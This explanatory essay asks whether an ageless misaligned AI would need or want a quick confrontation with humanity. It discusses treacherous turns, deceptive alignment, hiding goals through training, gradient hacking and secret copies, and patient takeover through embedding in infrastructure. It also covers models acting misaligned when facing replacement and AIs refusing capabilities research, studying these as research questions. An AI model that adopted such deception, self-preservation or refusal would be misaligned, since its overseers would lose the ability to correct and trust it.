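# Does AI catastrophe require a motive for rapid confrontation, and would it be sudden or gradual?

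## What the question is and how its parts differ

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 alluded to machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to present-day philosophers and computer scientists. The best-known modern version starts with a misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. It ends in a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

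The path to an AI catastrophe usually includes a confrontation, meaning an open move against human control, such as resisting shutdown or seizing resources by force. Some people doubt that an AI would ever have reason to make that move. A person who wants to rule a country has a few decades to do it, but a computer program does not grow old, so it can apparently wait if it might lose a fight today.

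### The argument from agelessness

Written out in steps, the doubt looks like this:

1. Agents force quick confrontations because their time is short.
2. An AI does not age.
3. So an AI lacks a comparable reason to act quickly.
4. An extinction-level catastrophe requires a quick confrontation.
5. So AI will not cause one.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, but *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*, comes close to the first three steps. Hall writes that mortality limits how far ahead people can sensibly plan, and that instincts inherited from shorter-lived ancestors make them undervalue even the future they will live to see. An AI has no set lifespan and may have to live for a very long time in a world that its own actions helped to make, so it has more to lose from bad conduct. As Hall puts it, "forever is a long time to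 try to hide an illicit deed". In a talk, *Ethics for Machines*, he gives the example of early chess programs that looked only a few moves ahead and would take a pawn with the queen, then lose the queen. He argues that cheating among intelligent neighbours is a similar blunder, because sooner or later somebody finds out.

Hall does not go on to steps 4 and 5. He doubts that a dominant AI could appear overnight, but for reasons unrelated to ageing: the hardware was scarce, the software did not exist, and a new mind would need years to mature. Some of this is dated, such as his expectation that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. His case for good behaviour also depends on someone being left to discover and punish the crime. He concedes something similar when he lists among the "bad news" that AIs may differ in ability far more than people do,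 and that such gaps could remove the pressure to cooperate.

The conclusion in step 5 is about extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, also counts any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. This could include a world where billions of people are fed and housed but can never again overrule the machines they live under. So a sound argument against extinction would not rule out permanent subjugation unless someone also showed that subjugation requires a quick confrontation.

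### Four questions about speed

The argument uses "quick" in two senses. In the steps about ageing, it means soon, because a mortal agent cannot put the fight off. In the step about extinction, it means abrupt, with the fight over before people can recover. An agent could put off an attack for thirty years and then finish it in an afternoon. A defender of the argument therefore needs a further premise to connect the two senses, perhaps that an AI with no reason to attack soon will never find a good reason to attack at all. Two other questions about speed get mixed in with these, and all four should be treated separately.

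Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. It rightly distinguishes this growth from takeover, which it treats as one of several challenges the growth would bring.

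Takeoff speed was also the main subject of the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which began in late 2008 as a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects them. The two disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, a process known as "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI good at designing AIs would build a better one, which would build a better one still, and the first system to start might far outpace all others. Hanson expected a gradual, decentralised process in which the first mover would gain no such lead. A post on the economics site Econlib supported his view, assuming superintelligence arrives at all. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a live rematch in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and a further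 post by Hanson in 2014.

That debate about growth bears only indirectly on the argument from agelessness. If one system can outgrow all opposition in a week, it has little need to wait. If capability grows slowly across many competing systems, a hostile one might have to hide for decades while its rivals improve. But when a hostile system would act depends on what it expects to gain by moving now rather than later, which neither man's view of growth determines.

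How abruptly the harm arrives is another question. Kasirzadeh calls the conventional picture "decisive" risk, meaning the risk of existential catastrophe from one abrupt, large-scale event. Step 4 of the argument assumes this picture.

The last part of the question is when the outcome becomes irreversible. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. This could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his cases, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the danger seriously any more.

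A hypothetical case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose AI systems overtake human researchers within a single year. One of them is misaligned, but it behaves impeccably for twenty years while banks, ministries and power companies hand their work over to it. In the eighth year, the last engineers who can run the electricity grid without it retire. In the twentieth, it cuts the power, and most of the resulting deaths occur within months. Takeoff was fast, the hostile act came late and the harm was abrupt, but people had lost their chance to prevent the harm twelve years earlier, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

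Ord's position on this question can be hard to classify. Kasirzadeh cites Ord as a proponent of the view that catastrophe would be abrupt, because Ord describes existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and as the point where humanity failed. Kokotajlo quotes a different passage, in which Ord recommends focusing on the time when people can still act rather than the time when the disaster happens, and gives the delayed effects of climate change as an example. The passages are consistent if "decisive" refers to the moment that settles the outcome, since even a decline lasting a century could contain such a moment.

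### Why a misaligned AI might seek power, and when

The usual explanation for why an AI would want control is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A robot cannot fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off. A system built to make paperclips will make more of them if it has more money and computers and nobody can change its goal. "Want" here means only that the system picks the actions it expects to serve its goals, so it need not hate people or enjoy ruling them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise by imagining an agent that maximises expected utility (it weighs the value of each outcome by its probability) and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Power counts as a convergent goal if such an agent would more likely than not choose the option that brings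 more of it. Tarsney concludes that the claim is at least partly true, but that it is often impossible to say which of two options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. He argues that the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that an AI would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that to cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about everything else that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity in pursuit of its goals. Thorstad finds that neither the leading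 informal argument nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish that an AI would be like this. He also considers the recorded cases in which training produced the wrong goal far too minor to support the claim. In one case, an agent trained to open chests with keys began hoarding the keys.

Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal suggests that a language model need not interpret an instruction as crudely as the old thought experiments assumed. But it is very weak evidence about a system that conceals its aims, because such a system would give the same answer. Thorstad remarks that an AI bent on disempowering people would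 be unlikely to announce it.

Thorstad is attacking an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that by 2070 powerful, goal-directed AI will be feasible and people will have strong incentives to build it, but that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. It also holds that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. None of these premises requires the AI to be in a hurry. Anyone who uses AI's agelessness as an objection to Carlsmith therefore has to show that disempowerment on that scale could not happen unless the AI was in a hurry.

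Nick Bostrom addresses timing in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a future in which smarter AI has for years also been safer AI. Automated cars crash less as they improve, and military robots do less collateral damage. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The system cooperates better as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Then comes the treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while weak strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

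As long as people can switch a system off or retrain it, open misbehaviour defeats the system's own purposes, whatever they are. A misaligned AI that understands its situation will therefore act much as an aligned one would, so good conduct in the sandbox does little to tell them apart. The AI has a motive to hide its plans until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to prevail over all opposition. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the same argument, that future systems will have an incentive to hide their true objectives until people can no longer interfere, and notes that researchers often call this "deceptive alignment".

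Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and two of his variations matter for the question of ageing. In one, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy and pursues it for a long time by being helpful, charming and profitable. Once it becomes clever enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. Nobody could have caught this AI plotting in its early years, because it had not yet thought of the plan. In the other, even an AI with a very short life could be following a long-term plan. It expects its programmers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals, so it may be willing to malfunction in some reassuring way and let them shut it down to make them trust the next system more.

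The treacherous turn already involves a patient AI. Bostrom and a defender of the five steps can agree that a weak system has reason to hold back. They disagree about what it does once it is strong. In Bostrom's story, it attacks when the balance of power allows, regardless of how much life it has left. Other reasons for delay also don't depend on ageing. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that still relied on people to maintain its hardware and power supply would doom itself by killing everyone. It might try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but AI Impacts thinks it would struggle to win over all of them. This reason for delay no longer applies once machines can do the work, and it is a stronger argument against early extinction than against early takeover. It also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which AI Impacts does not take for granted.

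### Three responses

People who agree that an ageless AI would be patient can still draw very different conclusions. One is that the danger is smaller. Hall's picture of an AI with an endless future to protect supports this conclusion, as does the argument that each year of waiting gives people another year to find and fix the fault. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what the AI would lose by waiting, and on whether its reasons for restraint would still apply after a large shift of power in its favour.

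Another conclusion is that the danger is merely delayed. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees that a hostile AI could be patient, but thinks waiting would make it harder to resist when it finally acts. He can accept the first three steps with little change, and even the fourth, because a late confrontation can still be over very fast.

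The remaining response rejects the fourth step outright, holding that the danger never depended on a decision to attack. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until it cannot recover, does not require a hostile agent. Neither does gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. If either could end in an existential catastrophe, we could infer little from an AI's lifespan about whether such a catastrophe will happen.

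## Whether mortality is what makes agents hurry

The argument from agelessness starts from the claim that mortals force quick confrontations because their time is short. Economists have worked out how much a risk of dying should reduce a person's patience. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Menahem Yaari (1965) considered a consumer who must divide their spending between now and later without knowing when they will die. A chance h per year of dying acts like adding h to the discount rate, the rate at which the consumer values things less the later they come.

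The derivation is short. Suppose plain impatience leads someone to discount the future at rate ρ. If they were certain to live, a benefit of v at time t would be worth v × e^(−ρt) to them today. But if they face a constant hazard rate h, here the yearly risk of death, their chance of still being alive at time t is e^(−ht). The benefit is therefore worth

v × e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = v × e^(−(ρ + h)t)

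A perfectly patient person with a 3% yearly risk of death should plan like an immortal with a discount rate of 3%.

The source of the risk, whether heart disease, a firing squad or somebody deleting a file, makes no difference to this calculation. Ageing is special only in that it raises the hazard each year, so a ruler who keeps putting off a war runs a greater risk of dying with each further year of delay. Under a constant hazard, an agent that finds it worth waiting this year will find it worth waiting next year too, unless its prospects have changed.

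Ageing alone does little to determine whether an agent hurries, as a hypothetical case shows. An agent can try to seize power today with a 50% chance of success, or wait ten years for a 90% chance. It is not inherently impatient, and it gets nothing if it fails or does not last the ten years. The two human hazard rates in the table below come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The lower one is the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, who die mostly from external causes such as accidents. People who kept that rate for life would live about 1,400 years on average. The rates for the two programs are invented.

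| Agent | Yearly hazard | Expected time left | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who never ages | 0.07% | 1,400 years | 89% | Wait |
| Person with an ordinary lifespan | 2.5% | 40 years | 70% | Wait |
| Program likely to be shut down within several years | 20% | 5 years | 12% | Act now |
| Program likely to be shut down sooner | 50% | 2 years | 0.6% | Act now |

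In this example the ordinary mortal should wait, while both ageless programs should act at once. The break-even hazard is about 5.9% a year, which means an expected 17 years left. The first step of the argument, that ageing matters a great deal to people, is correct, since removing ageing would cut their hazard from 2.5% to 0.07%. But the third step, that an AI lacks a comparable reason to act quickly, holds only if the AI's total hazard is low, and an AI that doesn't age can still face a high hazard.

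The calculation also assumes that the agent cares only about what it will be around to enjoy. A parent saving for a child and a revolutionary working for a cause both value some things that will happen after they die. Death stops them from acting but does not make the result worthless to them. An old revolutionary with reliable successors may have no reason to hurry, much like Bostrom's short-lived AI that lets its programmers shut it down so that they will trust the next one.

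### Old leaders and war

If a shortage of time made people force confrontations, political leaders near the end of their lives should start more of them. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) found in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* that older leaders were generally more likely to start and to escalate militarised disputes. But in personalist dictatorships, where one person holds power, the risk fell with age.

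The general finding fits the first step, but the exception is hard to reconcile with it. A personalist dictator is freer than an elected prime minister to act on a private fear of running out of time, so the effect of mortality ought to be clearest among such dictators. Age is also a poor measure of urgency, because older leaders tend to have more experience and longer careers, and countries that choose them may differ from those that choose young leaders.

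A leader's expected time in office is arguably a better measure, because losing office ends the ability to start a war, as dying does. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, which is the opposite of what the first step predicts. Perhaps insecure leaders also have the most to fear from a defeat, or are too busy at home. These studies report correlations across leaders who differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of having less time left. They give some support to the idea that older leaders fight more, but very little evidence that a short future is the reason.

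### Haste among the builders

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, mortality gives the people deciding when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, a reason to hurry. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

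His first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would give them 1,400. If x is the probability that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put it at 33%.

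Launching later may also be safer, so the second model asks how long to wait. It uses a yearly hazard of death before launch, m₀ = 1/40, and a lower one after a successful launch, m₁ = 1/1,400. The probability that a launch would kill everyone starts at p₀ and declines at rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens at time t, the expected years of life remaining are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

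The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The value of t that makes the total largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the starting risk is 50%. If safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, then under the formula it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 10% a year, the best delay is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. At 90% a year, the best delay is under two years, and the final risk is about 1%. Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, while the longest waits fall in between.

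In this model, agents hurry because ageing will kill them. If people had already stopped ageing before the launch, m₀ would equal m₁, the formula's denominator would be zero and the best delay would be infinite. With 1,400 years ahead of them, the model gives them nothing to gain from the launch, so they would never take the risk.

But the result changes if superintelligence is expected to make life better as well as longer. Bostrom's fuller model allows for this and adds a discount rate. Suppose life after the launch is twice as good, people discount the future at 3% a year, the starting risk is 50%, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. His formula then gives a best delay of about 5.7 years for people who age normally and about 19 years for people who have already stopped ageing, who should then accept a 19% chance of universal death. So people who don't age should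 wait longer, but not indefinitely. The same could be true of an AI that expected control over the world to serve its goals better than its present position and that discounted the future even slightly.

Bostrom's model also shows that Yaari's rule, which treats a risk of death like a discount rate, holds only when the agent faces the same hazard whatever it does. Adding a 3% discount rate to the choice between launching now and never launching lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. Impatience makes a person less willing to gamble here because most of the benefit lies centuries away. A higher death rate before launch has the opposite effect because it worsens the alternative to gambling. If acting would remove the hazard, the hazard becomes a reason to act. A dictator who wins a war still ages, but an AI that took control from the people able to delete it would have removed one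 of the main threats to its survival.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and then to slow within a year or so. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier date than young and healthy people, because they are less likely to survive a delay. This reasoning applies the first step of the argument from agelessness to patients and voters.

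The most serious objection concerns whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, all of whom would have died anyway. Many people, including some without children, care whether humanity continues, and using a model that leaves this out will justify more risk than they would accept. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is the whole of ethics. He sets aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future generations. He notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be best from that perspective if they reduced existential risk.

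The model also scores a 32% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 32% of people die. Bostrom says his probability of doom can be read as the expected fraction of people killed. Yet few would support killing a third of humanity to give the rest longer lives. Exposing everyone to the same risk is fairer than choosing victims, but it could leave no survivors, so anyone who cares about future generations has reason to consider it worse.

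The model also gives everyone the 1,400 years, although access to treatment could be very unequal. Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch. But he treats this possibility as a variation and does not estimate how likely it is. He also leaves out outcomes worse than death.

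Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it identifies a source of hurry that the argument from agelessness leaves out. If people launch a dangerous system early because they are dying, the system's indifference to time will not delay the launch.

### Patience as a strategy

Yampolskiy argues that patience would make a hostile AI more dangerous. He begins with functional immortality, the idea that a program has no natural lifespan and can pursue goals over periods that human planners would consider irrelevant. He adds that such a system might experience time differently, so that decades would seem unimportant to it.

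Next, the system uses this time to accumulate resources, knowledge and trust. It becomes part of telecommunications, electricity grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, which gives it leverage while arousing little suspicion. People come to rely on it because it is convenient and makes them richer. It can then influence policy advice and how resources are allocated, and over the decades people give up control of systems they cannot do without. It asserts open dominance only at the end, when it expects human resistance to be negligible.

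The step from immortality to patience is the weakest part of the argument. Yampolskiy supports it by saying that evolutionary biology and behavioural economics often treat deferred gratification as a mark of intelligence. But deferring gratification is intelligent only when the reward is likely to be there later. If a squirrel's neighbours steal every nut it buries, it would do better to eat the nuts immediately. An intelligent AI should therefore wait when its prospects are improving faster than its hazard and discount rate erode them, as calculated in the table above. That wait could be a week or a century.

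Thinking quickly could also make a system less patient. A program that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would do a thousand years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. If it discounted the future by thinking time, it would treat a thirty-year delay as thirty thousand years. Its speed would make no difference if it discounted by calendar time or didn't discount at all. Immortality doesn't determine which of these a system would do.

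The middle steps are more convincing, partly because they do not require the system to have a secret plan during them. Companies adopt software that saves them money whether or not it is loyal. A patient AI would only have to avoid disrupting a process that people were already carrying out for their own reasons. The weak point is that people would have the same decades to develop better ways of inspecting AI systems, or to notice how dependent they had become and keep some manual skills alive.

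Yampolskiy doubts that extra time would help. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he describes confinement and similar safeguards as ways of gaining time, and says that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the same way as building a perpetual motion machine. Once people have built a superintelligence, he says, it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us". If he is right, a long delay would only postpone catastrophe. Many researchers think control is very difficult but possible, in which case thirty more years of work could be decisive.

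The interview also makes it harder to tell how long he expects a hostile AI to wait. He recalls telling an audience at a climate conference that climate change might take a hundred years to kill them, whereas AI would do so in "two, three years". Perhaps he meant that people would lose control in that time and that the attack could follow decades later, but this reading is a little generous because he was comparing when the two dangers would kill people. In his article on patience, he also calls sudden takeovers plausible. The article is best read as a warning that a hostile AI could wait, which is easier to defend than a prediction that it would.

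### What an immortal program would have to preserve

A language model exists as a file of numbers, called weights, and as the running instances that use those numbers to produce text or take actions. An instance may last for minutes and leave no memory behind, while the weights can last as long as somebody keeps a readable copy. People who call AI immortal are usually thinking of the weights, but only the instances act.

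Copying greatly reduces some risks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a human, can make as many copies of itself as the available computing power allows. If each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of three copies that year is 0.1%.

That calculation does not hold when the risks are linked. If a company keeps all three copies and there is a 5% chance each year that it decides to delete the model, no number of extra copies in its own data centres can bring the yearly risk below 5%. Copies on machines the company does not control would help, but making them secretly is risky, since a discovered copy might alert the company to the problem. Bostrom suggests that uploaded human minds with regular backups could live far longer than 1,400 years, but this too depends on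 someone keeping the backups and being willing to run them.

Whether a copy counts as survival depends on what the system's goals refer to. If its goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, it has no reason to prefer making them itself, and a copy or a different program with the same goal would do just as well. But a system whose goal is to keep its own instance running would gain nothing from a copy elsewhere, and might compete with it for computing time.

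Yampolskiy leans towards the first picture. In his interview with The Great Simplification, the host mentions having read that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had sacrificed themselves so that others could get away. Yampolskiy replies that the agents were clones, so each could easily regard the others as "also me". This is a second-hand account with an interpretation added, so it is weak evidence of what the agents were doing. Such behaviour also wouldn't require any idea of a self, because agents that share a goal can sacrifice one of their number whenever the loss helps the rest achieve it.

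The hardest case is a copy that somebody stores and never runs. If the system's goal is for its weights to keep existing, the stored file fully satisfies it. If the goal is to go on having experiences, assuming the system has any, storage is like a permanent coma and, in Bostrom's terms, adds no years of life. If the goal concerns the outside world, the file is useful only to the extent that somebody may one day run it where it can act. Even then, the copy may do nothing for the original goal if developers have retrained it to pursue a different one.

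A system's effective hazard is its yearly chance of being switched off multiplied by the chance that the switch-off is permanent. If a system has a 50% chance of being retired each year, and each retired system has a 2% chance of eventually running again with the same goals and enough freedom to pursue them, its effective hazard is 49% a year. Even if its backup stayed undamaged on a disk for a thousand years, the system would have almost as much reason to act before retirement as if its developers planned to erase it.

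## What waiting costs a system that does not age

An AI model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains them, so a misaligned model does not become more capable just by waiting. Its chances might improve if developers train it further, people trust it with more of their work, or a later model turns out to share its goals. These changes take time, and the third step of the argument from agelessness depends on how the gain from them compares with the dangers the AI faces in the meantime.

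*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting could be very dangerous for an AI. It describes an early AI with some random goal that means nothing to people. The AI understands that it is in training and earns high scores to avoid suspicion. If it then waits until victory is certain, as in the usual story, further training could alter its goal first. Its developers could also apply a new alignment technique, or abandon the model because a competitor has a better one or the board has fired the chief executive. People would hardly care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but it would be a catastrophe by the standards of the original goal.

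### Retraining

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A scheming AI, which pretends to be aligned to gain power later, tries to score well so that the algorithm has nothing to correct. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered a goal-directed model that was trained with standard methods, was somewhat better than humans and understood its own situation. He estimated about a 25% chance that such a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a way of seeking power later.

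He is less sure that the trick would protect the goal. The argument that it would is that once an AI does whatever scores well, its behaviour no longer depends on its ultimate goal, so training puts no pressure on that goal to change. But *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that training then does nothing to preserve the goal either. Carlsmith adds that a goal may not be cleanly separate from the abilities that training is improving. It may be a mix of habits and impulses, some of which change whenever the scores go up. An AI could try to steer its training from the inside, which researchers call gradient hacking, but according to much of the existing writing on the subject, this is extremely difficult.

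When an AI attempts a takeover depends on whether it learns to protect its goal before it becomes able to try. If so, it can wait through any amount of training while becoming more capable; otherwise, its first attempt will be, in the post's words, "urgent and under-prepared".

That attempt would come from a "minimum viable takeover AI", the post's name for the least capable system that could succeed. Such a system might be worse than people at many tasks and far better at others, with odd weaknesses like those of current language models. It would have to realise that a takeover would serve its goals and be confident enough of winning. It might meet one of these conditions long before the other, so it would be unwise to plan for a system that only just meets both.

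An AI might also accept a small change to its goal in return for a large gain in ability, but small changes add up. In a thought experiment well known on LessWrong, somebody offers Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. After taking it, he objects a little less to the next pill, and eventually he may have no objection left. An AI that accepted each revision as minor could end up pursuing something it would originally have fought to prevent.

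One commenter on the post thinks AIs are extremely unlikely to have fixed goals, and so doubts that they would rebel to protect them. If that is right, retraining gives AIs no reason to hurry, though a single-minded paperclip maker is also less likely. Another commenter says that besides attacking or hiding, an AI could trade with people, ask for legal rights or argue openly for its values, and that its writings might keep influencing people after it is deleted. For a system much weaker than the rest of the world, these options seem more promising than an attack that will probably fail.

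### Replacement by a newer model

Leading models do not stay in use for long. The table below gives the date in each model's official name, which is usually close to its release, and the date its developer stops offering it through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the rest from OpenAI's equivalent list. As of early December 2026, the shutdowns dated 11 December or later had not yet happened.

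| Model | Date in its name | API shutdown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
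| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

Companies remove models from consumer products sooner. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after the date in the model's name. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September 2026, although Anthropic intends to keep serving the model until at least February 2027.

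Popularity can extend a model's life. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some subscribers asked for more time, and then set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026. A version of GPT-4o has been available through the company's API since August 2024 and will remain there until January 2027. A scheming AI therefore has another reason to be agreeable, because users may object when its developer tries to retire it.

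Developers also announce these retirements in advance. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. An AI that knew its retirement date could plan around it, but it would get no such notice if its developers discovered what it was planning.

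Developers can slow the replacement of models too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and used the time for safety and security work. Such a pause delays a model's successor, but it also gives researchers more time to find whatever the current model is hiding.

A model's weights can be kept after it is retired. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety, because in tests some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences,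 but it does not promise to act on them. The promise about weights can reassure a model only if the model knows about it. The Decoder reports that Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have, includes that promise.

Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and by request on the API. The company does not commit to doing the same for every later model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A reader of the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested that developers could restart old models from time to time, which might do more to satisfy a wish for self-preservation than storage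 alone.

Preserving an AI's weights would still do little to reassure it if its goal concerns the outside world. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects to placating models in the first place. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should not have deployed that AI. He also imagines a company discovering that a deployed model can help build biological weapons. Keeping that model's weights might be reckless, since somebody could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out. In his view, Anthropic therefore should not have promised to preserve its models' weights.

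The argument about deployment is correct but incomplete, because companies have already deployed models that behave badly in tests when faced with replacement. For those models the choice is between a cheap measure that may help and no measure. The argument about theft is harder to answer. A commenter proposes storing a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, perhaps with a fixed date for deletion, but that date would restore some of the pressure the promise was meant to remove.

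### The successor problem

Bostrom's short-lived AI lets its programmers shut it down because it expects a successor with similar goals. Carlsmith tests that expectation with three generations of models that were hypothetical when he wrote. GPT-6 wants to produce a peculiar data structure, but OpenAI's security prevents it from escaping. GPT-7 will arrive a year later, and GPT-8, which will be able to escape, a year after that. GPT-6 may preserve its own goal by scoring well in training, but GPT-8 may not share that goal.

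To change that, GPT-6 would have to influence the training of GPT-7 under constant monitoring, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8. If each handover had a 70% chance of preserving the goal, both would succeed only 49% of the time. But similar training may give GPT-8 similar goals anyway, and GPT-6 could then help it escape without having influenced its training.

The problem gets worse once AI systems do the research that produces the next model. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a LessWrong post addressed in large part to such systems, argues that such an AI is building its own replacement rather than improving itself, and that its developer will discard it when the replacement is ready. The company will try to give the new model the company's goals and will probably fail. But there is little reason to expect the new model to share the old model's goals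 either, since the old model may have as much trouble aligning its successor as people had aligning it.

One commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, basically refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another game, the American AI would not work on capabilities until its lab put people it trusted in charge. The scenarios were invented, so they show only that people easily arrive at the dilemma once they think about it from the AI's side.

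Commenters also give several reasons why an AI might go ahead. It could reason, as human developers do, that a competitor's AI will build the successor if it refuses. Its developer could train the refusal out of it. An AI slightly more intelligent than people might be able to solve the alignment problem, which would remove the dilemma. An AI may also find it easier to improve itself than to build something new, because it can inspect and edit its own program, and the methods that produced it already work on systems like it. The commenter who makes this last point guesses that an AI with a lead of a few months over rivals could limit itself to careful self-improvement and still stay ahead.

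If none of these applies, the present model gains little by waiting, because the next model will be stronger and have different goals. It would do better to act before its successor arrives, slow the research down, or negotiate with its developers. Only the first option calls for a quick confrontation, and many people who worry about AI would welcome slower research.

### Rivals and discovery

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives several reasons why an AI indifferent to people would destroy them. One is that people who had just built a superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if people themselves might not. Soares thinks killing everybody would be easier than securing every piece of infrastructure against any future rival, or watching people forever in case they started building one.

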